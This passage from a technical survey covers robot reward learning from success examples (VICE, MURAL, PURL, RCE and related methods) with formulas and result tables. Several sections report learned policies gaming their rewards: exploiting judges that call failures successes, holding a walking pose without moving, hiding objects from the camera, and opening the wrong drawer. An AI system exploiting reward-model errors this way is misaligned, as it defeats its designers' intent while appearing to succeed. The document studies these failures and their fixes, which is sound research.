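Here, s is a state, a is an action, p is a learned score for success, and π is the probability that the current policy chooses the action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. If p is 0.3 and the policy chooses the action 10% of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.1, so the policy learns to choose the action more often. When π reaches 0.3, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

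At the equilibrium, D is 0.5 everywhere, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's behavior from the examples, and every action gets the same reward. In theory, p then gives the probability of success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is approximate. It treats the robot's states as if they came from an agent acting at random, but a trained policy visits some states far more often than others.

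VICE was tested in three simulations: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 meters away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The fixed classifier was trained on the same success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. The last column gives results for an agent that received a reward of 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere. Each number is the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, for agents rewarded at every step. A second objective, which required success only once, gave similar results.

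| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant finished almost as far from the goal as it had started. The maze result is less clear, because the runs varied by more than the gap between the methods. VICE beat the true signal on two tasks. That signal gives no guidance until the agent happens to reach the goal, while VICE's scores can rise along the way.

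However, VICE also labels the robot's real successes as bad. For an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of marked examples and robot states, a layout's ideal score is g / (g + v), where g is its share of the marked examples and v is its share of the robot's states. Six of the ten tidy photographs show the cutlery on either side of the plate, so g is 0.6 for that layout. It scores 98% when it makes up 1% of the robot's states, but 50% when it makes up 60%. The robot therefore gets less reward for this layout as it learns to produce it more often.

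A tidy layout that appears in none of the ten photographs has a g of zero, so once the robot has produced it, its ideal score is zero, the same as for scattered cutlery. Treating the robot's states as unlabeled instead of bad can reduce this problem, as the next section explains.

### Asking about the highest-scoring state

A person can correct some of these labels during training. Singh and colleagues had the robot periodically show its user one image and ask whether the task was done. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), or VICE-RAQ when it is combined with VICE.

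The robot asks about the state that the classifier has rated highest since the last query. Only an accepted state can be a false positive, and the robot is already trying to reach states with high scores. In the example with a million states, a query about a random state has a 0.1% chance of finding a false positive, compared with 91% for a random accepted state. Singh and colleagues also tried the more common approach of asking about the state where the classifier is least certain, but it worked less well. That approach uses queries on uncertain states that the robot may have no incentive to visit.

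A few dozen answers cannot remove 1,000 false positives one at a time, so the method works only if each answer also changes the scores of similar states. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" adds nothing, because every visited state is already labeled bad. A "yes" adds the state to the marked examples, which partly offsets its incorrect bad label.

Singh and colleagues made two other changes so that VICE could run on a real robot. The original version needed millions of steps of fresh experience, so they let the classifier and the policy reuse stored experience. The original also required an action with every success example. Photographs don't include actions, so they used one that the current policy would choose.

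The methods were tested on a real robot arm that saw only camera images, with 80 success examples per task. The last four columns show success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Queries | Practice time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
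| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

VICE-RAQ was the only method that learned all three tasks. Even with ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as 69%. The user judged at most 0.4% of the steps, so each task needed 105 to 155 human judgments in total.

The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one. A single goal photograph would have required one particular slot. For the cloth, Singh and colleagues also tried a handwritten reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position, but the robot moved the gripper straight there without draping the cloth.

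In simulation, Singh and colleagues started with only ten success images per task. VICE-RAQ learned to push a mug in all five runs, opened a door in nearly every trial, and did much better than the other methods at picking up a ball. On the door, the naive classifier and a true success signal both failed in all but one run. However, the robot also requested success labels throughout training, so it had more supervision than the ten images. Singh and colleagues also chose some training settings by comparing results on these same tasks, which is hard to do without a reliable measure of success.

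One of those settings made the classifier's scores change more gradually by training it on blends of two images with blended labels. For example, a blend of 70% success and 30% failure had a target score of 0.7. This greatly helped with the door and ball tasks but slightly hurt the pushing task.

### Rewarding uncertainty

Even a classifier without false positives can leave a robot stuck. If it perfectly separates the marked examples from the states the robot has visited, all of those visited states score near zero, and the robot has no indication of which way to go. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that common ways of smoothing the scores could instead mislead an agent. In a maze, for example, the highest-scoring state within reach might be just across a wall from the goal.

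MURAL gives the agent credit for states about which the classifier has little evidence. To score a state s, it considers two versions of the classifier, one trained with s added as a good example and one with s added as a bad example. The reward is

r(s) = p₁(good | s) / (p₁(good | s) + p₀(bad | s)),

where p₁ comes from the first version and p₀ from the second. If s resembles many known bad states, the first version struggles to call it good. With p₁ at 0.05 and p₀ at 0.99, for example, the reward is about 0.05. If s is unlike anything in the data, both versions can easily fit the added label, and the reward is about 0.5.

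The formula becomes a simple count if the classifier treats every state separately. Let G be the number of marked examples of a state and N the number of times the agent has visited it. Then

r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

The reward for an unmarked state is 1/2 before the first visit, 1/3 after one visit and 1/100 after 98 visits, so the agent has an incentive to try each unfamiliar state but not to keep returning to it. A neural network also generalizes across similar states, so new states that resemble the marked examples get a higher reward than other new states.

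Fully training two classifiers would take 15 to 20 seconds per state. Li and colleagues instead trained one network that could approximate either classifier after a single adjustment, which took about 0.009 seconds.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL with 150 success examples per task on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking ant and a robotic hand. It generally learned faster than VICE and succeeded more often. All the tests were in simulation, and the classifier received exact positions rather than camera images. In the maze where they measured exploration, the agent had visited only about 70% of the possible states by the end of training, because it favored those that led toward the examples.

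Another maze had five marked goals on the left and five unmarked goals on the right, closer to the start. MURAL found the unmarked goals, while VICE headed for the marked ones and got stuck. But the agent received a true reward when it reached an unmarked goal, so the experiment shows that MURAL explores well but doesn't show that it can recognize a kind of success nobody marked.

MURAL rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states because nobody has confirmed that they are good, which is the same reason a conservative classifier rejects them. Under the counting formula, an unvisited state can earn a higher reward than a marked one. Li and colleagues draw equal numbers of marked and visited states in each round, so this happens once the marked state makes up a larger share of the agent's visits than of the marked examples.

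In simulation, the agent can push the plates off the table a few times until the reward for doing so fades, but with real plates even one push is unacceptable. An engineer could use MURAL's reward for practice in simulation and a conservative classifier to judge the finished table.

### How often current detectors are wrong

Many engineers now use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, as the success classifier. They give it a video of the robot and an instruction, but no labeled examples of the task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. On assembly tasks that depended on close contact between parts, no model exceeded 60%. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose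 model except the smallest. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

The detectors tended to predict success when the evidence was unclear. Asking for more reasoning did not correct this bias. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best detector's accuracy by about two percentage points.

If a robot succeeded in only 10 of 100 attempts, a detector that correctly classified 77% of successes and 77% of failures would label about 8 successes and 21 failures as successes. A detector biased toward predicting success would mislabel more failures.

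Even a detector trained for a single task can make frequent mistakes. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize a folded sock, using 200 human demonstrations and 700 hand-labeled robot attempts. It still misclassified 10% to 20% of new cases. One common failure was a sock folded twice into a Z, which was hard to see without depth information.

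In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured how many of the episodes that a simulated robot accepted as successes were false successes, meaning that the task had actually failed. The share was 47.6% when the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other and 31.8% when it inserted a peg. These rates are not typical, because Bedi disturbed the objects to cause failures and used a deliberately crude check based only on the robot's joints. A second detector, trained on the final camera image and the true outcomes, caught 99% of the false successes with the cube and 94% with the peg.

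A stricter cut-off can also help. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model accepted too many failures when it gave a simple yes or no. Requiring it to assign "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. But a stricter cut-off doesn't catch failures that the model confidently scores as successes. In *RoboReward* (2026), for example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave a perfect score of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and a 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

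### What happens when robots train on these scores

Robots do learn to exploit such mistakes, as the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro results mentioned earlier show. In those experiments, Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. In the sample of failed attempts the researchers reviewed, the most common error for both judges was classifying a failure as a success.

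Their own reward model, SOLE-R1, reached the same standard on 24 tasks. When it failed, it more often gave scores that were too low or too flat to learn from, which is the problem MURAL addresses. Training on examples of failure helped it resist exploitation. When Schroeder and colleagues trained it only on near-expert videos and reversed clips of them, robots exploited it more, for instance by hovering near an object without moving it.

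A rising success rate can hide this kind of exploitation. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Opening the upper drawer instead counted as a wrong-object failure. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-object failure rate by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's true measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

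The same thing happened on a real robot. Over 120 trials, policies trained with Robometer opened the right drawer 17.5% of the time, up from 10.8%, and the wrong one 24.2% of the time, up from 8.3%.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognize. For telling successes from wrong-object failures alone, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. In a related set of attempts, Robometer's recommended test for success accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

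Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. The best policy under that limit multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original. With a large β, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32, so both became more common and attempts that achieved little became less common.

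We can check this roughly by giving every attempt the average reward for its type, which is 0.18 for the remaining failures. With β at 0.5, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%.

This suggests a test to run before training. The robot makes a few hundred attempts with its initial policy, a person or simulator labels the outcomes, and the reward model scores them. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for the test, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training.

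They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. When the robot had to stack a particular cube, training on the original scores had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. With the corrected scores there were none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. The fix depends on an instruction that names the right object. Ten photographs of a tidy table have no such instruction, so an engineer would have to decide which objects to put back.

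## Treating the agent's own experience as unlabeled

VICE treats every state the robot visits as bad, so the robot loses reward even when it succeeds. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (PURL; Xu and Denil, 2019) treats those states as unlabeled instead. A robot in training produces an unsorted mix of failures and successes, which is the kind of data PU methods were designed for.

### Separating success from failure

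Xu and Denil started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and the agent gets more reward the more its states look like the expert's. This works early in training, when nearly all the attempts fail. As the agent improves, its successful attempts come to resemble the demonstrations, but the classifier is still trained to tell them apart, and the only differences left have nothing to do with the task. For example, if the demonstrations were recorded by lamplight and the robot practices by day, the light distinguishes the two sets of frames once the robot can lay the table. A classifier that relies on the light rejects the robot's frames whether the table is tidy or messy, so the robot gets little reward either way.

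Xu and Denil argued that the classifier should separate success from failure instead of expert from agent. The demonstrations are confirmed successes, and the agent's attempts are a mixture. They therefore used Kiryo and colleagues' formula:

estimated risk = α · (loss on demonstrations, treated as success) + max{−β, (loss on the agent's states, treated as failure) − α · (loss on demonstrations, treated as failure)}.

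The only change is that the floor is at −β instead of zero, which allows for random variation between small batches of data. They set β to zero in five of their six main settings. (The 2019 preprint also prints a version for the logistic loss, with the two data sources swapped. The 2020 conference paper has it right.)

Suppose α is 0.5, β is zero and each mistake counts as a loss of one. A classifier that follows the lamplight rule accepts all the demonstrations and none of the robot's states, so the difference inside the braces is 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. This is below the floor, so the training algorithm adjusts the network to accept more of the robot's states, until it accepts about half of them.

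The formula doesn't determine which half of the robot's experience the network accepts. If the robot practiced partly by lamplight, accepting the lamplit half would give the same risk as accepting the tidy half. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which half the network accepts depends on what it learns most readily. The correction also does little for a tidy layout that appears in no demonstration. Unless the network treats that layout as similar to a demonstrated one, the formula penalizes accepting it as much as ordinary classifier training would.

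Unlike photographs of finished tables, demonstrations include frames from before the task is done. These frames all count as successes, even the first, when the robot has not yet touched anything. Failed attempts begin the same way, so the two classes overlap.

### Checking where a reward model can be trusted

The second use of PURL applies when a person has already scored some states and an engineer has trained a reward model on the scores. The model may be accurate on those states and far too generous elsewhere. Xu and Denil trained a separate classifier to recognize where the model is reliable. Its positive examples are the scored states, on which the engineer can check the model's errors, and its pool is the agent's experience. The agent then receives

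reward = the model's prediction if the classifier's score is above 0.5, and zero otherwise.

"Good" means the prediction is reliable, so a scored photograph of a messy table is a positive example too. If nobody has scored a bare table, the classifier should reject that state, so pushing the plates off the far edge would earn nothing. The rule requires rewards that are never negative, because if a messy table earned −1, a robot could improve its reward by moving to an unfamiliar state worth zero. Like a conservative concept, the rule also withholds reward from unfamiliar states that are desirable.

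### Results on three simulated tasks

Xu and Denil tested both uses in simulation. In the walker task, a two-legged figure had to walk forward. The other two tasks used a robot arm and a tray with a banana and three colored blocks. The arm had to lift the banana in one task and stack the red block on the blue one in the other. The classifiers and reward models received only images, but the policy received exact positions and joint readings, which made its part of the problem easier.

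The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward. For the reward models, Xu and Denil used the same number of trajectories, taken from different stages of such a policy's training and scored with the true reward.

| Task | Trajectories | Time steps recorded | α for imitation | α for checking rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lifting | 50 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
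| Stacking | 200 | 80,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Even the smallest set contains 2,000 times as many frames as the ten photographs of tidy tables, although neighboring frames are nearly identical.

For imitation, they compared the PU classifier, with and without the floor, with the original GAIL and a version of GAIL trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored images, which makes memorization harder. Each result averages five runs. All the methods came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, the original GAIL learned nothing useful, while the PU version with the floor learned much faster than GAIL with altered images and came close to the expert. On stacking, the PU version with the floor fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

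The classifiers' scores on lifting support the explanation. GAIL's classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it was trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations. The PU classifier accepted every demonstration in both groups. Both classifiers rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures, so a test on failures alone would not have revealed the difference.

The experiments on checking rewards compared PURL with the floor to four alternatives: a reward model alone, the lowest prediction from several reward models, a classifier that treated the agent's states as bad, and PURL without the floor. On the lifting task, only PURL with the floor matched a policy trained on the true reward. On the stacking task, treating the agent's states as bad worked as well as PURL at first but then got worse, while PURL reached the best possible result.

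The agents trained on the reward model alone found several exploits:

- The walker held a walking pose without moving.
- In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the model continued to predict a high reward.
- In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

PURL withheld the reward in all three cases. However, Xu and Denil were scoring behavior that agents had learned from a different reward. Agents trained on PURL itself did well at lifting and stacking, which is stronger evidence that it is hard to exploit.

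They also tested whether an irrelevant difference would mislead the classifiers. In the lifting task, they replaced the 5-centimeter cubes around the banana with blocks measuring 4 by 4 by 8 centimeters, but only where the robot practiced. A person would hardly notice the change, but a classifier could separate the two sources of images from the blocks alone. The PU methods did better than their counterparts in both uses, and the reward check worked nearly as well as before.

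### Why α drifts during training

Here the pool is the robot's own experience, so α rises as the robot improves. Xu and Denil point this out but keep α fixed. They note that others have studied PU learning with shifting data, but leave adapting those methods to reward learning for later work.

We can work out what a fixed value does if the robot's tidy frames have the same mix of layouts as the marked ones. Let α′ be the assumed share and α the true one. Without the floor, the score that minimizes the PU risk is

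score = (α′/α) · P(good | x), up to a maximum of 1.

An ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of marked and robot frames gives P(good | x) / (P(good | x) + α). The table compares the two for a frame that is certainly tidy and for one with a 20% chance of being tidy.

| True α | Tidy frame, ordinary classifier | Tidy frame, PU with correct α | Tidy frame, PU with α fixed at 0.5 | Doubtful frame, PU with α fixed at 0.5 |
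|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 100% | 56% | 11% |

Early in training, the fixed value is too high, so the classifier accepts doubtful frames, though the floor limits this error. Late in training, the value is too low, and the PU classifier's score for a tidy table is barely higher than the ordinary classifier's.

The classifier trains on a memory of past attempts, and the early failures in it slow the drift. If the share of successes rises steadily from zero to 90% and the memory keeps every attempt, α in the memory reaches only 45%. Fixing α at 0.5 may then be about right by the end of training.

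Xu and Denil varied α on the lifting task. The classifier rejected everything at low values and accepted everything at high ones. At 0.5 it classified both unseen demonstrations and known failures correctly, and the policy performed best. For checking rewards, 0.5 also gave the most accurate predictions and the best policy. The best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, so they searched for it separately each time. This search requires a way to measure how well the finished policies perform, which someone with only demonstrations may not have.

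They also report that, with α set to 0.5, the classifier accepted a growing share of the robot's states during training, ending near 0.5. This doesn't confirm that half of the states were successes, because the formula pushes the share toward the chosen α.

In the conference version, Xu and Denil added that the imitation method does not fully eliminate the problem. Performance on lifting and stacking leveled off and eventually declined. They suspected that the constantly changing data was the cause, and described choosing α adaptively as an open challenge. They had earlier suggested setting α by a planned schedule or a running estimate. The estimators described earlier could in principle supply that estimate, but they assume that the robot's successes resemble the demonstrations, which may not hold if the robot settles on a single way of succeeding. A person could instead judge a random sample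 of the robot's memory every few hours. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* avoids α by recording whether each attempt succeeded and updating the reward model as the policy changes.

### Learning from stored experience

α does not drift if the pool never changes. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied PU learning to a fixed collection of past robot attempts, from which a policy can learn without any further practice. Their method, ORIL, trains a reward model on demonstrations and unlabeled attempts, uses it to score all the stored data, and then trains a policy. The policy copies a stored action only when a learned value function rates that action above the policy's own choice. To limit memorization, the reward model trains on only half of the unlabeled attempts, while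 the policy learns from all of them.

The robot-arm data contained 8,000 episodes per task, about a quarter of them successful. Żołna and colleagues used 161 to 298 of the successes as demonstrations and left the rest in the pool. For two of the four tasks, the table shows the average number of steps, out of 400, on which the task was solved. Each number is an average over three runs.

| Method | Slide (189 demonstrations) | Stack banana (298 demonstrations) |
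|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Copy all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, pool treated as bad | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, PU | 214 | 257 |
| Learned reward, TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

TRAIL, an alternative to PU learning, penalizes the reward model if it can distinguish demonstrations from other attempts by their first ten frames, before anything relevant has happened. It did about as well as PU learning on the sliding task but much worse on the banana task. Treating all the unlabeled attempts as bad did no harm on one of the four tasks. On the sliding task, even the policy trained with PU learning kept the task in a solved state for only about two-thirds as many steps as a policy trained on the true reward.

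ORIL also worked with very few demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with between 1 and 53 demonstrations per task. ORIL was the best method on five tasks, tied with copying all the episodes on three, and did worse on one. On a swimming task with a single demonstration, it scored 518 out of 1,000, compared with 458 for copying everything. But the pool for that task held 199 other episodes, many of them worth copying.

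Żołna and colleagues set α to 0.5 throughout, about twice the share of successful episodes in the robot-arm data. In another test, they left α unchanged but doubled the data for four control tasks by adding only poor episodes, which roughly halved the share of good ones. ORIL's score rose by 10% on one task and 1% on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. Copying everything did worse on all four. ORIL seems to tolerate a wrong α better than PURL did on the lifting task, possibly because its policy only chooses among stored actions and so has less freedom to reach states that the reward model overrates.

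### Sorting data of mixed quality

Later methods use PU learning to pick out the useful parts of a large collection of mixed quality. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) starts with confirmed expert data that makes up only 0.1% to 0.4% of the collection, finds similar behavior in the rest, and trains a policy to copy it. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) also uses the weaker data. Its policy copies the actions that look most expert and learns from the rest which actions lead toward highly rewarded states.

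These methods still need a value for α or a substitute for it. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* and *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) both leave α for the programmer to choose. *A Simple Solution* reports that its results were not sensitive to the choice. It uses α only in a preliminary classifier, which selects states that are probably bad. A second classifier then trains on the demonstrations and those states, so an error in α may matter less.

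*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the roles, treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture and the agent's own behavior as the known class. This helps when some demonstrations are unreliable, but it again assumes that the agent's behavior is all of one kind.

A method called COMPILER-E does estimate the proportions in its data. As *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes it, people compare pairs of demonstrations and answer only when one is clearly better. Their answers produce two collections, each still a mixture of expert and non-expert behavior, and an estimator of the kind described earlier recovers the expert part. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* uses no comparisons. It alternates between estimating each demonstrator's skill and retraining the model that scores their actions. Both methods estimate the quality of the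 demonstrations, not the rising share of successes in an agent's own experience.

### Learning what to avoid

PU learning can also teach a robot which states to avoid. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses unsafe decisions as the confirmed examples. A decision counts as unsafe if an accident, such as a fall, follows within ten steps. All other decisions are unlabeled, because a robot can come close to falling without doing so. The risk classifier trains first on recorded demonstrations, then on the robot's own experience. The method achieved the best ratio of reward to accidents in three of four simulations, with three runs in each.

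In this setup the class prior is the share of unsafe decisions, so it should fall as the robot learns to avoid accidents. Zhang and Guo note that existing methods can estimate it, but they do not report updating it during training.

In other cases an expert has demonstrated only safe behavior. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) considers a robot that knows its goal but not which areas are off limits. If the robot finds a route that earns more reward than the expert's, it has probably passed through a forbidden area, but nobody knows where. The method therefore treats the expert's states as permitted and the states along the robot's route as unlabeled.

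They used Elkan and Noto's lowered cut-off, which is half of c, the share of permitted states that are labeled. They described how to estimate c from the classifier's highest score on the demonstrations, but set the cut-off by hand in their experiments, which used 6 to 45 demonstrations. The changing pool of unlabeled states also caused what they call constraint forgetting. Once the robot learned to avoid a forbidden area, it produced no new data there, and the network could start to classify the area as permitted again. They reduced the problem by storing the most clearly forbidden states from each round and reusing them.

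This method assumes SCAR, which here means that the robot moves through permitted areas in much the same way as the expert. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes a second method that needs neither SCAR nor α. It labels states as forbidden if they are far enough from every demonstrated state, then trains an ordinary classifier. A robot using this method to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for an earlier method.

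The second method can be very cautious. In a task with obstacles in three dimensions, it identified 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it ruled out was forbidden. The robot entered forbidden space on fewer than 1% of steps. The result depends strongly on the distance limit, which is hard to set when a state has many different kinds of measurement. For a simulated cheetah whose state has 18 measurements, Peng and Billard chose the limit by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unrestricted policy were forbidden, which is close to assuming an α of 0.2.

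## Learning values directly from success examples

VICE and PURL learn a reward from the marked examples, and reinforcement learning is then used to find actions that lead to it. Recursive classification of examples (RCE), developed by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains a single classifier instead of learning a reward. The classifier predicts from the current state and a possible action whether the task will be done later, and the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest predictions.

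### How recursive classification works

RCE defines "later" with a discount γ, a number slightly below 1. It treats the robot's run as if it could end at each step with probability 1 − γ. The classifier should predict the chance that the state is good when the run ends. With γ = 0.9, the run continues for nine more steps on average, so quick successes count for more than slow ones.

The method's predicted chance of success is the odds, C/(1 − C), where C is the classifier's score. Suppose the robot has taken an action 100 times in the same state and 40 of those attempts led to success. An ideal version of the method would count the 40 successes as good examples and all 100 attempts as bad ones. The score would be 40/140, about 0.29, and the odds would be 40/100, which is the success rate.

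The photographs don't identify those 40 attempts, because they show only finished tables. RCE therefore splits future success into success now and success later:

odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(good | s) + γ · average of odds(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state in terms of the states that can follow it.

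For example, suppose the gripper is holding the fork in state A and has it just above its place in state B. In state G the table is tidy and stays that way. The robot moves from A to B to G, and γ is 0.9.

| State | Calculation | Odds | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| A | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

If the last movement worked only half the time and otherwise broke the plate permanently, the odds would fall to 0.45 at B and about 0.41 at A.

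RCE has to find these numbers without knowing P(good | s). It repeats five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task and stores every transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state.
2. The algorithm draws some marked examples and pairs each with an action that the current policy would choose.
3. It draws some stored transitions and calculates w, the classifier's current odds at the next state.
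4. It adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss below.
5. It adjusts the policy toward actions with higher scores.

The loss is

The loss for the classifier C is −(1 − γ) · average of log C over marked examples − average of [γw · log C + log(1 − C)] over stored transitions.

The first term raises the scores of marked examples. The log(1 − C) term lowers the score of every stored state, and the γw term raises it again if the classifier gives the next state a high score. For a stored state that isn't good itself, the best score is γw/(1 + γw). At B, where w is 1, this is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, as in the table.

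The predictions spread backward from the goal. If all the odds start at zero and each round applies the Bellman equation exactly, the odds at G, B and A are 0.1, 0 and 0 after one round. After two rounds they are 0.19, 0.09 and 0, and after three they are 0.27, 0.17 and 0.08.

Unlike PURL, RCE does not need α, the share of good states. The full derivation multiplies the term for marked examples by α, but the published loss leaves it out. This makes the odds too large by a factor of 1/α but doesn't change their order. If A, B and G each make up a third of the stored states, their odds are 2.43, 2.7 and 3.

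Eysenbach and colleagues proved that RCE converges if the classifier stores a separate number for every state and action. They also proved that, if the classifier is accurate, always choosing the action with the highest score gives a policy at least as good as the previous one. Neither proof covers a neural network that is still learning.

### What the examples leave undetermined

RCE never calculates P(good | s), but its results depend on it. By Bayes' rule,

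P(good | s) = P(good) · P(s | good) / P(s),

where all the probabilities on the right describe the person who collected the examples. The photographs give P(s | good), the share of marked outcomes that show state s. They don't give P(s), how often the person was in that state at all. This is why the ten photographs in the first section were consistent with a success rate of either 10% or 100% for the same layout.

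Eysenbach and colleagues assume by default that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's stored experience. They point out that VICE and other earlier methods implicitly relied on the same assumption.

The assumption can distort what the robot learns. Suppose six of the ten photographs show the first layout and four show the second, while the robot's stored frames show the first layout 3% of the time and the second 1%. The ratios are 0.6/0.03 = 20 and 0.4/0.01 = 40, so RCE treats the second layout as twice as likely to be good. But the two layouts may be equally tidy, and the second may just be harder for the robot to produce.

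In *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) treat a set of success examples as implicitly defining a reward. The reward for a state is proportional to how often it appears among the examples, divided by how often it appears in the stored data. Copying one photograph five times therefore raises the reward for the layout it shows, even if the person didn't mean to express a preference. Marking only the clearest cases also changes the reward.

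### Preparing for the worst case

The alternative is to assume nothing about how often the person visited each state. In robust example-based control, the robot looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable visit frequencies consistent with the examples.

If a robot always produces the same layout, the worst case is that the person also spent nearly all their time on that layout. The photographs of that layout would then be weak evidence that it usually succeeds. The robot can reduce this risk by dividing its time among the marked outcomes.

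Eysenbach and colleagues showed that the best policy under this rule is the one that minimizes a squared Hellinger distance:

H² = Σ (√p(s) − √q(s))²,

where p is the share of marked examples that show state s and q is the share of the robot's discounted time spent there. The distance is zero when the shares match exactly. The worst-case chance of success is proportional to (1 − H²/2)². The table shows the result when half of the marked examples show each of two layouts, and the robot spends all its time on one or the other.

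| Time on the first layout | Time on the second | H² | Worst case, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.21 | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Such a policy still succeeds part of the time if some of the marks are wrong. But if both layouts are tidy, a robot that alternates between them doesn't benefit the household, and it wastes time if one layout takes much longer to set.

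In practice, RCE can behave somewhat like the robust version without any change to its loss. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on a simple navigation task with two groups of marked goals. Trained on a fixed, evenly spread set of transitions, the agent went straight to the nearer group. When it kept collecting data with its current policy, it learned to visit both. Frequent visits made the nearer goals more common in its stored experience, which lowered their odds. The same effect lowers VICE's reward for a layout that the robot has learned to produce.

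The theory behind this is weaker than the worst-case result. Under strong assumptions, the robust policy is a stable point of repeated RCE, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it. One version of the proof assumes that the agent can spend every step in a marked state, which is impossible for a robot that starts with an untidy table.

### What RCE learned from 200 examples

Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE 200 success examples for each of seven simulated tasks. In five tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box or move an object into a bin. In the other two, a robotic hand had to open a door or hammer a nail. The agents received exact positions, and the researchers used the tasks' true rewards only to measure performance.

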